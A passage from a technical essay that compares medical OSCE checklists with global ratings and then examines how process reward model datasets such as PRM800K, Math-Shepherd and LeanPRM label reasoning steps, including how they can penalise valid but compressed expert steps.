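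This makes the Ottawa result less of a contradiction than it first appears. At most of the stations where checklist scores rose with training, candidates had to explain their approach, which resembles a geometry expert writing up a proof rather than planning one. The physicians in the 1999 study were conducting an interview, which did not require them to say each consideration aloud.

The same examiner also filled in both instruments in Ottawa, which Wood and Pugh regard as a major limitation. An examiner who has just ticked most of a checklist may give a high rating, or may tick a doubtful item for a candidate who seems impressive. Either habit would make the two sets of scores rise together. Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, avoided this by using checklists to score 39 medical students and a single global rating per station to score another 57 at the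 same eight stations. The ratings were as reliable as the checklists, and the two correlated about equally well with a multiple-choice test. This shows that examiners can give consistent ratings without a checklist, but because the study included only students, it can't show how either instrument treats experienced doctors.

Ilgen and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, with 1,819 trainees, that used both checklists and rating scales to measure the same performance in a simulation. Scores on the two correlated at 0.76 on average. Pairs of examiners agreed slightly more on checklists (0.81) than on rating scales (0.78), which contradicts an older view that checklists only look objective. Wood and Pugh counted 25 of the studies that found no difference between the instruments, seven that favored rating scales and two that favored checklists.

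The review makes a good case for checklists in surgery, endoscopy and resuscitation, which supplied most of the studies. Ilgen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to cognitive tasks, because nearly all the studies involved technical tasks. The same person completed both instruments in 39 of the 45 studies.

### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that the studies covered different ranges of experience. The Ottawa candidates were all residents, but in the 1999 experiment practicing physicians scored lowest on the checklist. If the decline begins after training, a study of trainees would not show it, however many stations it included.

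But experienced specialists sometimes score higher. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* compared interns, residents and consultants (senior specialists) as they performed an ultrasound scan of the heart. The median checklist score was 110 for interns, 264 for residents and 307 for consultants. The consultants' scores varied widely, from 109 to 390, so the lowest was just below the intern median. Two examiners agreed much more closely on the checklist (0.95) than on the global rating (0.61).

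The contrast probably arises because the steps serve different purposes. A heart scan is largely meant to produce a set of images, and even a consultant has to take each one. In a diagnostic interview, the doctor asks questions to reach a diagnosis and can skip some once they know enough. A checklist is therefore safer for grading a procedure than an interview.

Specialty may matter too. Hodges and colleagues cautioned that psychiatry may differ from other fields in important ways. The effects of specialty and difficulty are hard to separate, because the psychiatry stations were set at the level of clerks and the Ottawa ones at the level of fourth-year residents. A hard station gives an experienced candidate more chances to earn marks that a beginner can't.

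Wood and Pugh note that examiners have also moved away from checklists of everything a candidate could ask or do, and toward checklists of the key features of each case. Their own stations used the newer kind.

### Which items deserve marks

*Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) compared 155 fourth-year students' scores on the old and new checklist designs. Faculty at four Chicago-area medical schools wrote six cases with checklists of the old design, each about 20 items long. Four clinicians then made shorter checklists by picking out the items that helped to distinguish between the competing diagnoses in each case.

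| Measure | Long checklist | Short checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the simulated patients who completed it (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| How well an item separates strong from weak candidates | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Generalizability of the scores | 0.504 | 0.533 |

The short list did better on every measure, although it only slightly improved generalizability, or how likely a candidate is to score similarly on a different set of cases. Yudkowsky and colleagues concluded that items a student can perform without thinking add variation to the scores that is unrelated to clinical reasoning. The study supports shorter checklists, but none of its candidates was an experienced doctor, so it doesn't show that shorter checklists would have raised the physicians' scores in 1999.

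An invented case shows how a shorter checklist could help and where it could go wrong. A patient has a painful, swollen calf, which could be a blood clot or a skin infection. Of the 20 items on the checklist, five help to tell the two apart, such as asking about recent surgery and looking for broken skin. A student works through all 20. A physician covers those five and five others, and gets the diagnosis right. The student scores 100% on the full checklist and the physician scores 50%, but both score 100% on a checklist of only the five useful items.

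The short list removes the physician's penalty but doesn't show that the physician is better, because a student who asked everything without knowing which answers mattered also gets full marks. To tell them apart, the examiner would have to ask what the findings meant, or set a case hard enough that asking everything takes too long. The short list may also leave out something important. Asking about a penicillin allergy won't distinguish a clot from an infection, but the answer could determine which antibiotic is safe.

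Examiners can keep such items but give them different weights. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, describe a British final-year examination in which exploring the strain on a patient's carer earns up to four marks and adequate hand hygiene earns two. Some items combine several simple actions. A candidate can earn zero, one or four marks for exploring a patient's history of falls and risk of pressure ulcers, so the examiner judges the questions together instead of ticking off each one.

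Homer and colleagues rescored the examination with one mark per item instead of weighted marks. This would have changed the result for eight candidates (3%), and the result decided whether a candidate had to take 12 more stations. Assuming that roughly a tenth of all candidates were borderline, the researchers estimated that these eight made up about 30% of the candidates close to the pass mark. The weights barely changed the reliability of the scores, which was 0.69 with them and 0.68 without.

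The number of good candidates who fail a checklist is harder to estimate, because someone has to decide which candidates were good. In *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015) compared examiners' overall grades with checklist results for 230 fourth-year students at one station.

| Checklist result | Examiner: clear fail | Examiner: borderline | Examiner: clear pass or better |
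|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 26 | 166 |
| Fail | 7 | 22 | 9 |

Of the 175 students whom the examiners clearly passed, nine (5%) failed the checklist. If the examiners were right, those nine received too little credit. The 26 borderline students who passed the checklist are weaker evidence that it gives too much credit. The pass mark in this examination is set at about the score expected of a borderline candidate, so many of them will pass by design. Pell and colleagues think such mismatches often arise because an examiner notices something the checklist doesn't cover, such as unsafe practice. They found a substantial mismatch of some sort at 15–20% of the stations they had analyzed over four years.

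### Thoroughness and competence in AI grading

A checklist score measures competence only if competent people do the things on the list, and the 1999 experiment tested that by using the checklist to score practicing physicians. Developers who score AI responses against a rubric face the same problem, and they could test the rubric by scoring answers from recognized experts before using it on a model. If the experts lose marks for items that don't affect the quality of their answers, the developers should change the rubric.

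Graders can't interpret a model's low score the way they would a doctor's. Hodges and colleagues knew who the practicing physicians were before anyone scored an interview, so they had a reason to suspect the checklist when that group scored lowest. A model has no comparable record of training and practice to establish its competence on a particular problem. It may solve a hard problem and then fail an easier one, so even a strong average doesn't show whether one short answer reflects knowledge or a lucky guess. Graders have to get that evidence from the problem itself, for example by changing its details to see whether the method still works.

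The answer to a question that a doctor didn't ask is also harder to recover than a step that a mathematician didn't write down. A reader who knows the theorem can reconstruct the reasoning behind "so 50 squared". But if a doctor doesn't ask a depressed patient about suicidal thoughts, and the patient doesn't mention them, even an expert may be unable to infer the answer from the rest of the interview. A grader is right to take marks off there, however experienced the doctor and however accurate the diagnosis. The same applies to an AI system that recommends a drug without asking what else the patient takes. If it asks but leaves out a routine line of its reasoning, a pharmacist could fill in the gap.

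## The labelling rule behind PRM800K

The people who label training data for a process reward model need a rule for marking steps, and the model learns to favor the steps that the rule favors. OpenAI wrote an influential rule for PRM800K, the dataset of step labels that Lightman and colleagues released with their 2023 paper. Under this rule, labelers give the lowest mark to any step that is wrong or too hard to check.

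The problems come from MATH, a collection of competition problems for high-school students. A single model, built on GPT-4 and trained to put each step on its own line, wrote all the solutions. The released data records positive, neutral and negative labels as 1, 0 and −1. The researchers collected 1,085,590 labels and used about 800,000 of them for training, covering 75,000 solutions. The rest came from quality-control questions or from tasks that labelers couldn't complete.

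In the first phase of the project, which supplied about 5% of the labels, labelers rated several alternative versions of each step. In the second phase, they read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. For example, one released record contains a model's 16-step attempt to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The labeler gave 0 to the first two steps, which restate the goal and propose factoring both numbers. The third step incorrectly factors 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000, so the labeler gave it −1 and did not have to rate the other 13.

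Stopping at the first negative step saves a lot of labor, and it loses little if that step really is the first mistake. But a labeler who stops at a valid step that is hard to check may leave a real mistake further down unmarked. Most phase 2 solutions contained a mistake, because the researchers chose solutions with wrong answers but high scores from their current PRM. Only 13% of the solutions in that phase ended correctly.

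### Thirty seconds without a pencil

In the phase 2 instructions, the three labels are Great, Okay and Bad. A Great step must be correct, verifiable, appropriate given the steps before it, and insightful, meaning that a smart person might reasonably try it.

A step counts as "verifiable" if checking it should take a labeler no more than about 30 seconds, or somewhat longer if the labeler is rusty in that area of mathematics. Labelers may use a calculator for simple arithmetic, but if they feel they need paper and pencil, they should mark the step Bad "because it wasn't explained well enough". They may also look up a theorem, but if a quick web search doesn't settle the matter, the step is Bad.

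A valid step that fails this test can't be labelled Okay either, because Lightman and colleagues require even neutral steps to contain only computations that are easy to verify. The step therefore gets −1, the same label as a false statement, gibberish or an obvious dead end.

The instructions are also strict about missing cases. In one example, a solution to x² + x = 0 rewrites the equation as x(x + 1) = 0, assumes x is not 0, divides by x, and answers −1. The last step is Bad because 0 is also a solution. In a second version, the writer only needs to show that the solutions are integers, finds −1, and writes "QED". That is also Bad, although the missing case is trivial. If the writer adds that 0 is an integer too, every step is good.

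### A factorization in six lines and in one

In another MATH problem, the solver must factor x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4 completely over the integers and then add the factors' values at x = 1. OpenAI's model solved it in 4.5% of attempts. The table condenses one successful solution and adds a way for a labeler to check each line.

| Line of the solution | How a labeler could check it |
|---|---|
| With y = x⁴, the polynomial is y² + 3y − 4 | At a glance |
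| That is (y + 4)(y − 1), so we have (x⁴ + 4)(x⁴ − 1) | 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 × (−1) = −4 |
| By the Sophie Germain identity, x⁴ + 4 = (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2) | Search for the identity by name and substitute |
| x⁴ − 1 = (x² + 1)(x² − 1) = (x² + 1)(x + 1)(x − 1) | Difference of squares, used twice |
| None of these factors can be factored further | The three quadratics are always positive, so they have no real roots |
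| At x = 1 the factors are 5, 1, 2, 2 and 0, which add up to 10 | Mental arithmetic |

Every line should pass. The fifth skips a step by giving no reason, but a labeler who knows some algebra can supply the reason in a few seconds. Lightman and colleagues' trained PRM ranked this solution first for the problem, so the omission evidently did little harm.

Now suppose an expert writes only this:

x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4 = (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)(x² + 1)(x + 1)(x − 1), so the sum is 10.

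The line is correct, fits the problem, and is insightful, so its label depends on whether the labeler can verify it. The last three factors multiply to x⁴ − 1, which most labelers could work out in their heads. The first two are harder. A labeler who notices that they are (x² + 2) + 2x and (x² + 2) − 2x can use the difference of squares to get (x² + 2)² − 4x², which is x⁴ + 4, and will finish within the 30 seconds. A labeler who doesn't notice has to multiply three terms by three terms and collect the results, will want a pencil, and should therefore mark the line Bad.

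In another attempt at the same problem, the model treated x⁴ + 4 as a difference of squares and arrived at (x² + 2)(x² − 2)(x² + 1)(x + 1)(x − 1). This is wrong, because at x = 2 the original polynomial equals 300 and this product equals 180. The expert's product does equal 300 there, which is evidence that it is right but not proof, since two different polynomials can agree at one value. A labeler could quickly check both lines this way with a calculator, but under the instructions both can still end up with −1.

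The expert could avoid the problem by adding "because x⁴ + 4 = (x² + 2)² − (2x)²". That clause is much shorter than the six-line solution and gives the labeler the one idea that is hard to find.

### Where the instructions favor unusual solutions

Lightman and colleagues gave labelers the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them toward a particular path. In the earlier *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), annotators of grade-school problems saw a reference solution next to the model's. They looked for the first major mistake, defined as either incorrect information or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Ease of checking was not part of that definition.

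Withholding the reference solution protects a writer who uses an unlisted method, but it also makes a shortened version of a familiar method harder to check. A labeler who could see the six-line factorization would have no trouble following the one-line version.

The instructions also allow a step to be rated Great if it leads in the wrong direction, as long as this isn't immediately obvious, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from ideas that don't work out. In one solution that the trained PRM ranked first, the model looks for a number whose square leaves remainder 2 when divided by 23. It tries 3, which fails, then 5, which works but leads to an even answer when the problem requires an odd one, and finally −5, which gives the right answer, 17. The solution shows both false starts, and both are easy to check.

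Labelers were also supposed to downgrade stalling. If the task is to find the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, writing out the first few powers of 2 is rated Great because it reveals a pattern. Somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, writing out further powers becomes only Okay.

Most of that downgrade disappeared, however, when the labels were used. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral labels as positive when they scored whole solutions, which raised accuracy by less than one percentage point under their product rule. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the same choice in *ProcessBench* when they trained their own PRM on the data. So although the instructions discourage both excess detail and excess compression, the trained models mostly learn to penalise compression. A solution that lists too many powers of 2 is treated nearly the same as one that lists just enough, while one that compresses too much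 is treated as if it contained an error.

### Why a true step might deserve a bad label

The best argument for the 30-second rule is that the labeler can't tell the expert's factorization from a confident guess without checking it. If labelers passed steps they hadn't checked, the PRM would learn to reward assertions that look plausible, and a model trained against that PRM would be rewarded for making more of them.

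A correct final answer doesn't show that the steps are correct either. Zheng and colleagues asked experts to check solutions written by language models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest set, made up of Olympiad-level problems. Those models are old now, but a labeler who gave them the benefit of the doubt on hard problems would often have approved a mistake.

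Labelling time also matters. At the full 30 seconds each, more than a million labels would take about 9,000 hours. Without a limit, a few dense steps could take as long as hundreds of ordinary ones.

Lightman and colleagues also treat readable reasoning as a goal in itself. They argue that process supervision is more likely to produce reasoning people can interpret, because it encourages models to follow a process humans endorse. On this view, the expert's line is worse than the six-line version, even though both are correct, because fewer people can follow it. The argument is sensible, but their experiments don't test it, because they used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions and never to train the model that wrote them.

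These two defenses of the rule lead to different policies once checkers improve. A strong language model or an algebra program can confirm the factorization almost instantly, which removes the worry about unchecked steps. The wish for readable reasoning would still justify a human threshold, even for steps a machine has verified. A developer who uses a machine to label steps has to decide whether the threshold was meant to ensure that steps are checked or to keep the reasoning readable.

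### What a single label leaves out

Even if the expert's line deserves a penalty, −1 is a poor way to express it, because the false factorization gets the same label. That error requires fixing the mathematics, while the expert only needs to add a clause. A model trained on the label receives the same signal in both cases, as with the half marks in DeepSeekMath-V2, and could respond by abandoning a correct method.

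In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to train a PRM to recognize different kinds of error, but a −1 label gave them too little information. They had a 32-billion-parameter language model re-examine each step labelled −1. It judged whether the mathematics was right, whether the step was consistent with earlier steps, and whether it was both error-free and a good move toward the solution. If the step passed all three checks, they discarded the example as inconsistent with the human label.

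Discarding these steps is reasonable, but some of them may be valid, compressed steps that labelers had found hard to check. Others will be mistakes by the labeler or the model. Someone who sorted through them could estimate how often PRM800K marks down sound mathematics. The released labels alone aren't enough for that estimate because they don't record why a step got −1.

OpenAI could have included a separate label from the start for steps that are "possibly right, but not explained well enough". The instructions do include a fourth option, Unsure, for anything they don't cover, but labelers are supposed to use it sparingly. A separate label would have taken little extra work, and developers could then have decided how severely to treat such steps, as they already can with neutral ones.

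The threshold also varies between labelers. Lightman and colleagues screened applicants with 30 questions and admitted those who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time, so two admitted labelers could still differ considerably. More expertise helps only up to a point. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training, who still hesitated over competition problems when they weren't sure of the right approach, so the researchers gave them reference solutions but told them to check each step anyway.

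How a solution is divided into steps also affects its grade. Under a limit of 30 seconds per step, two easy lines could fail if printed as one paragraph, even though they would pass if printed separately. Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from models that differed in how they divided their work, some into tiny fragments and others into long paragraphs, so they had a language model redivide every solution into steps of more even size.

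### The rule in later datasets

*VersaPRM* applied the OpenAI criteria outside mathematics and used a language model as the labeller. The researchers generated solutions to multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, history and biology, and had Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) find the first bad step in each. The prompt defines GOOD, OK and BAD steps in terms adapted from Lightman and colleagues. A step is BAD if it is incorrect or if it "requires significant effort to confirm due to poor explanation". Detailed calculations and obscure references count as significant effort. The prompt omits the pencil and the 30 seconds mentioned in the OpenAI criteria, and it doesn't explain what effort means for a language model.

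The model labeled 84,098 solutions and flagged a bad step in 47,163 of them. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83% of the "correct" labels but only 70% of the flags. This suggests that many of the negative labels are doubtful. It doesn't measure how often the model marked solutions down for brevity, because the sample contained only 60 flagged solutions and the disagreements could be about anything.

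The written criteria may not be what made the labeler harsh. When the researchers removed both the definitions and the correct answer from the prompt, agreement on the solutions originally labeled correct fell from 83% to 7%, presumably because the model now marked errors in nearly all of them. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two removals.

Other projects kept the three labels but dropped the test of effort. The labeling prompt in *WizardMath* (2023) assigns −1 only to incorrect steps and 0 to ambiguous, misleading or unhelpful ones. The manual for *MR-GSM8K* (2023), which covers grade-school problems, defines a negative step as one that leaves the path to the correct solution and tells annotators not to treat redundancy as an error.

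Zheng and colleagues took a middle position. Their annotators looked for the earliest error in each solution and counted a missing justification as an error only if it affected the solution's validity. The expert's factorization is valid without the missing lines, so an annotator following this convention should accept it, while a labeler following OpenAI's instructions should reject it if they needed a pencil to check it.

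| Rule | Expert's one-line factorization | False factorization |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | −1 if the labeler needs a pencil | −1 |
| *VersaPRM* | BAD if the model judges it hard to confirm | BAD |
| *WizardMath* | 1 | −1 |
| ProcessBench | No error | Error |

The difference matters when developers train a PRM under one convention and test it under another. A PRM that had learned OpenAI's rule perfectly would lose points on ProcessBench each time it flagged a valid but badly explained step, and its developers might mistake the lower score for poor mathematics. The same thing can happen with newer data, since *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) labels the first step that isn't justified.

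There is little sign so far that PRM800K makes reward models too strict overall. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on it accepted 95% of the fully correct solutions to grade-school problems and 86% of those to the hardest problems. Its larger weakness was leniency, because it located the first error in only 53% of the flawed solutions to grade-school problems and 30% of those to the hardest problems. But the solutions in that test, like those in PRM800K, came from language models that mostly spell out their work, so a PRM could do well on them and still reject a single line in which an expert skips steps.

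## Step labels produced by sampling and by a proof assistant

PRM800K took more than a million human judgments, so developers have looked for ways to label steps without people. In continuation sampling, a language model tries to finish the solution from each step, and the label depends on how often it succeeds. LeanPRM, a method from October 2026, pairs each sentence of a proof with a line of code that a program can check. Both methods remove the 30-second limit but still mark down some sound steps.

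### Labels from attempts to finish the solution

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) is the best-known example of continuation sampling. A developer cuts a solution off after some step and has a language model, the completer, write K continuations from there. A program compares each final answer with the known right answer. If c of the K answers are right, the step's soft label is c/K. Its hard label is 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 otherwise. If three of eight answers are right, for example, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

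*Math-Shepherd* produces step labels without anyone reading the steps. It defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer, and each label estimates that potential for one particular completer. To test the labels, the researchers checked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand and found that hard labels based on four continuations were right 86% of the time.

A valid step can get a bad label if the completer can't reliably continue from it. Suppose an expert opens with an unfamiliar method, and the completer reaches the right answer from there only 10% of the time. The chance that eight independent continuations all fail is 0.9⁸, or 0.43, so the hard label will often be 0 even though the step is valid. If the completer succeeds half the time, that chance falls to 0.004.

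| Completer's success rate from a valid step | Chance that all 8 continuations fail | Chance that all 32 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 0.004 | Almost 0 |

Sampling more continuations helps, but it takes more compute and also makes false steps more likely to be labeled correct. If the completer recovers from a false step 10% of the time, the step's hard label will be "correct" with probability 0.57 after eight continuations and 0.97 after 32. *Math-Shepherd* also reports more false positives as the number of continuations grows.

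Soft labels don't solve the problem, since the expert's valid step would get a label of about 0.1. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) describes a PRM trained directly on soft labels, on the theory that values near 0 or 1 are reliable and should count for more than values near 0.5. Under that theory, a label of 0.1 is fairly strong evidence that the expert's valid step is wrong.

### Why a shortcut can raise the label

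The factorization problem that OpenAI's model solved in 4.5% of attempts shows the opposite effect. Suppose that model is the completer and a solution begins by substituting y = x⁴. This step is correct but routine, so the success rate probably stays near 4.5%. At that rate, all eight continuations fail about 69% of the time.

Now suppose the solution begins with the expert's single line, which gives all five factors and ends "so the sum is 10". Nearly every continuation will repeat that answer, so the line gets a label close to 1. Continuation sampling tends to score the expert's line above the substitution, whereas a labeler following OpenAI's instructions would accept the substitution and might reject the expert's line.

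The method would also give the top label to someone who wrote "the sum is 10" with no factorization. It scores a step higher the closer it is to the answer, regardless of how the writer got there. Valid shortcuts also score higher for this reason. If five steps remain and the completer gets each one right 90% of the time, its chance of finishing correctly is 0.59. Taking the next step correctly raises that chance to 0.66, while validly skipping ahead four steps raises it to 0.90.

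Some developers reward this kind of progress explicitly. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes an earlier method that adds a bonus based on how much a step improves a reference model's chances over the previous step. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) label a step positive only if the success rate after it is at least 0.9 times the rate before it. This rule is fairer to routine steps on hard problems, because a step that leaves the rate at 4.5% passes on average.

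This rule is much harsher on unfamiliar methods. If four of eight continuations succeeded before the expert's step, at least four of eight must succeed after it for the step to pass. A completer with a 10% success rate would meet that threshold about once in 200 tries, but would earn an ordinary hard label of 1 more than half the time. The researchers also had a language model judge every step and kept only solutions where its judgments matched all the labels. A sound but unfamiliar step would therefore more often be excluded from the data than be included as a mistake.

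### How much sound work the labels reject

The clearest evidence comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by the Qwen team at Alibaba. The team labeled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by continuation sampling and once with a language model as judge, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. They also trained one PRM on the *Math-Shepherd* data and another on PRM800K, and tested all four on ProcessBench.

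| Source of the training labels | Correct grade-school solutions accepted | Correct olympiad solutions accepted | First errors found in flawed olympiad solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation sampling | 91.2% | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| Language-model judge, same solutions | 99.0% | 97.1% | 24.7% |
| Continuation sampling, *Math-Shepherd* data | 95.9% | 93.8% | 7.4% |
| Human labelers, PRM800K | 95.3% | 87.3% | 35.7% |

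The PRM trained on the team's own continuation labels rejected 59% of the correct olympiad solutions but only 9% of the correct grade-school ones, as expected, since completers fail more often on hard problems. The PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data accepted nearly everything, including most of the flawed solutions, so continuation sampling doesn't always make a PRM strict. Language models wrote the test solutions, so the comparison doesn't measure how much PRMs penalize expert shortcuts.

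A developer who used the PRMs only to choose among solutions could easily have missed the problem. When picking the best of eight solutions, the PRM trained on the team's continuation labels was right 65.9% of the time on average, slightly more often than the one trained on PRM800K, at 64.9%. Taking the most common answer did better than either, at 66.2%.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) used four completers to label 3,400 solutions that people had already checked, then looked at where the labels were wrong. Labels that flagged an error too early came mostly from problems the completer rarely solved. With the more capable Qwen completers, labels that flagged an error too late came mostly from problems they usually solved, because a strong completer can correct a mistake and still reach the answer.

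Their correction divides the soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem and caps the result at 1. If one continuation in eight succeeds, the soft label is 0.125. The corrected label is 1 if the completer solves the problem 10% of the time, but 0.25 if it solves the problem half the time by its usual method. The correction compensates for a hard problem but not for an unfamiliar method, and a label of 0 stays at 0. Ding and colleagues apply it only to steps shortly before the first apparent error, and they avoid labeling solutions to problems that the completer seldom solves. This makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out the problems on which an expert's work is most likely to look strange.

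Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K. They tested seven completers of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The hard labels agreed with the human ones only 61% to 67% of the time, and the largest completer's labels agreed no more often than the smallest's. Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels, since PRM800K gives −1 to valid steps that are hard to check.

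In one example, a solution correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10. A PRM trained on continuation labels scored this step 40 out of 100, although it scored the preceding conversion 91.

Xie and colleagues corrected the sampled labels in two ways. They first had a language model discard any continuation that succeeded by correcting the step under review. They then trained a PRM, replaced labels that differed sharply from its predictions, and repeated the process. After these corrections, the PRM found the first error in 36% of flawed olympiad solutions, up from 13%, but it still accepted only 60% of the correct ones, the same as before. On the hardest problems in the test, acceptance rose from 55% to 62%. The corrections mostly helped the PRM catch mistakes and did little to stop it from rejecting sound solutions.

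The Qwen team used a simpler filter, keeping a solution only if continuation sampling and a language-model judge located the first error in the same step. This left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on that 40% did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for all the data. The team also tried requiring more than one of eight continuations to succeed before labeling a step correct, and each increase in that threshold made the results worse.

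*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, because it treats positive labels based on few successes as the noisiest. The difference comes partly from how it defines noise. It counts a positive label as unreliable if the completer's underlying success rate is probably low, which is true of many lucky guesses and also of a valid step that the completer doesn't understand.

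### Continuations as a test for guessing

Developers can also use continuations to reward a model during training. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) cut each solution off after 90% of its reasoning and have the same model finish it eight times. They replace the original answer's reward with the average success rate of these continuations.

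Continuations of correct short solutions to hard problems were right as little as 74% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that many such answers are lucky, and they deliberately let training penalize a correct answer whose continuations mostly fail. Having the model continue its own solutions is more defensible than using a separate completer, because a model should usually be able to follow its own reasoning. With this training, a 30-billion-parameter model reached 95.4% on a 2026 mathematics competition, against 91.5% with ordinary outcome rewards.

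However, a sound solution can look much like a guess in those scores if its decisive idea comes in the last 10% of the reasoning. The cut removes that idea, and the continuations have to reproduce it. The scores therefore don't show that every solution marked down was a guess.

### A formal line for every sentence

Continuation sampling needs a final answer to compare with, and a proof has none. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues label proofs with Lean, a program that checks proofs written in its formal language.

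A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, wrote proofs in numbered steps for about 17,800 theorems already stated in Lean. It paired each sentence of ordinary mathematics with the formal line that carried it out. The model got no feedback on whether Lean accepted its lines, so it couldn't repair or hide its mistakes.

If Lean accepted the whole proof, a second model call checked that the prose matched the code, and every step counted as correct. If a line failed, the second call classified the fault as mathematical or only a coding fault, and could try once to repair a coding fault. For a mathematical fault, the steps before the failure counted as correct, and the failing step and everything after it counted as incorrect. The corpus has 10,634 proofs (6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect) with 152,005 step labels.

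Lean would easily check the factorization example with a standard command that expands both sides of an identity and compares them. The expert's five factors would pass and the false factorization would fail, without a labeler having to notice the difference of squares. Showing that the factors can't be factored further would take more work, as it would on paper.

Lean checks only the formal line, not the sentence paired with it. A sentence that skips a step passes if the code fills the gap, and a sound sentence fails if its code is wrong. The prose also follows the order of the code, so the corpus probably contains few of the reorderings people use when writing for each other.

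A solver who notices and fixes a mistake gets no credit for the fix, because every step after the mistake is already labeled incorrect. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. Their PRM estimates the probability that each step breaks sound reasoning and the probability that it repairs an earlier error.

### What the LeanPRM audit found

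Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 audit samples of the labels without showing it the labels. In the first audit, it read proofs from the corpus before the final filtering. It disputed the label on only one of 52 proofs labeled correct. Of 47 proofs labeled incorrect, it found an error in 27 and none in the other 20.

The second audit looked at the steps where proofs had failed, 30 from each of six error classes. The judge had to decide whether each step was both true and adequately justified.

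| Reason recorded for the failure | Steps judged sound |
|---|---|
| Rewriting in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 |
| Theorem misapplied | 26 of 30 |
| Other formal failure | 26 of 30 |
| Automation misused | 23 of 30 |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 |
| Invalid inequality bound | 13 of 30 |

The top four classes are formal failures, and the judge considered 77% to 93% of those steps sound. In one case, a proof used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, which is true and was what the argument needed. The step failed because the code gave the library's version of that fact in a form Lean didn't accept. The researchers removed every proof that first failed in one of these four classes, about a third of the incorrect proofs.

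The bottom two classes, the largest groups of mathematical errors, stayed in the data. The judge still considered 13 of 30 steps sound in each class. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of these were also correct steps with faulty code, which the second model call had mistaken for mathematical errors. The two classes make up about half of the incorrect proofs that remained. If the audit is right, roughly a fifth of the proofs labeled incorrect have a sound step marked as their first error, not counting any in the smaller classes. This estimate is rough because it relies on 60 steps and on a judge that was a language model from the same family as the ones that wrote the proofs.

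One proof from the researchers' test set shows how this can happen to a compressed argument. The problem is to prove that, among 1,985 different whole numbers with no prime factor above 25, there are four whose product is a fourth power. In the proof, a number's pattern is whether each of the nine primes below 26 appears an odd or even number of times in its factorization, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a square.

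Step 5 claims that any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate matching pairs. This is true, and the step includes the reason. While more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must match, so you can set that pair aside and repeat. Lean rejected the code, and the step is labeled incorrect as an unjustified assumption. The researchers defend the label by arguing that the written argument doesn't justify the count.

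Two of the four commercial models tested accepted the whole proof. The other two marked step 6 as the first error. That is a better choice than the labeled step, because step 6 counts the square roots of the products instead of the pairs, and two pairs can share a root (1 × 36 and 4 × 9 both equal 6²). The proof does have a gap, but the label seems to place it one step too early.

### Better verifiers, with one exception

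Despite these doubtful labels, models trained on the corpus checked proofs better than models trained on PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on each dataset for the same number of updates. Each test below uses a different measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Before training | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
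| LeanPRM-Bench (200 held-out proofs) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify (difficult proofs) | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| PRMBench (finding the first error) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad proofs graded by people) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same process as the training data, so a model could score well on it by learning that process's mistakes. The olympiad result is more convincing because people graded the proofs, but the practical gain was small. When the LeanPRM model chose one of 16 olympiad proofs, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice and 33.2% for the model trained on PRM800K.

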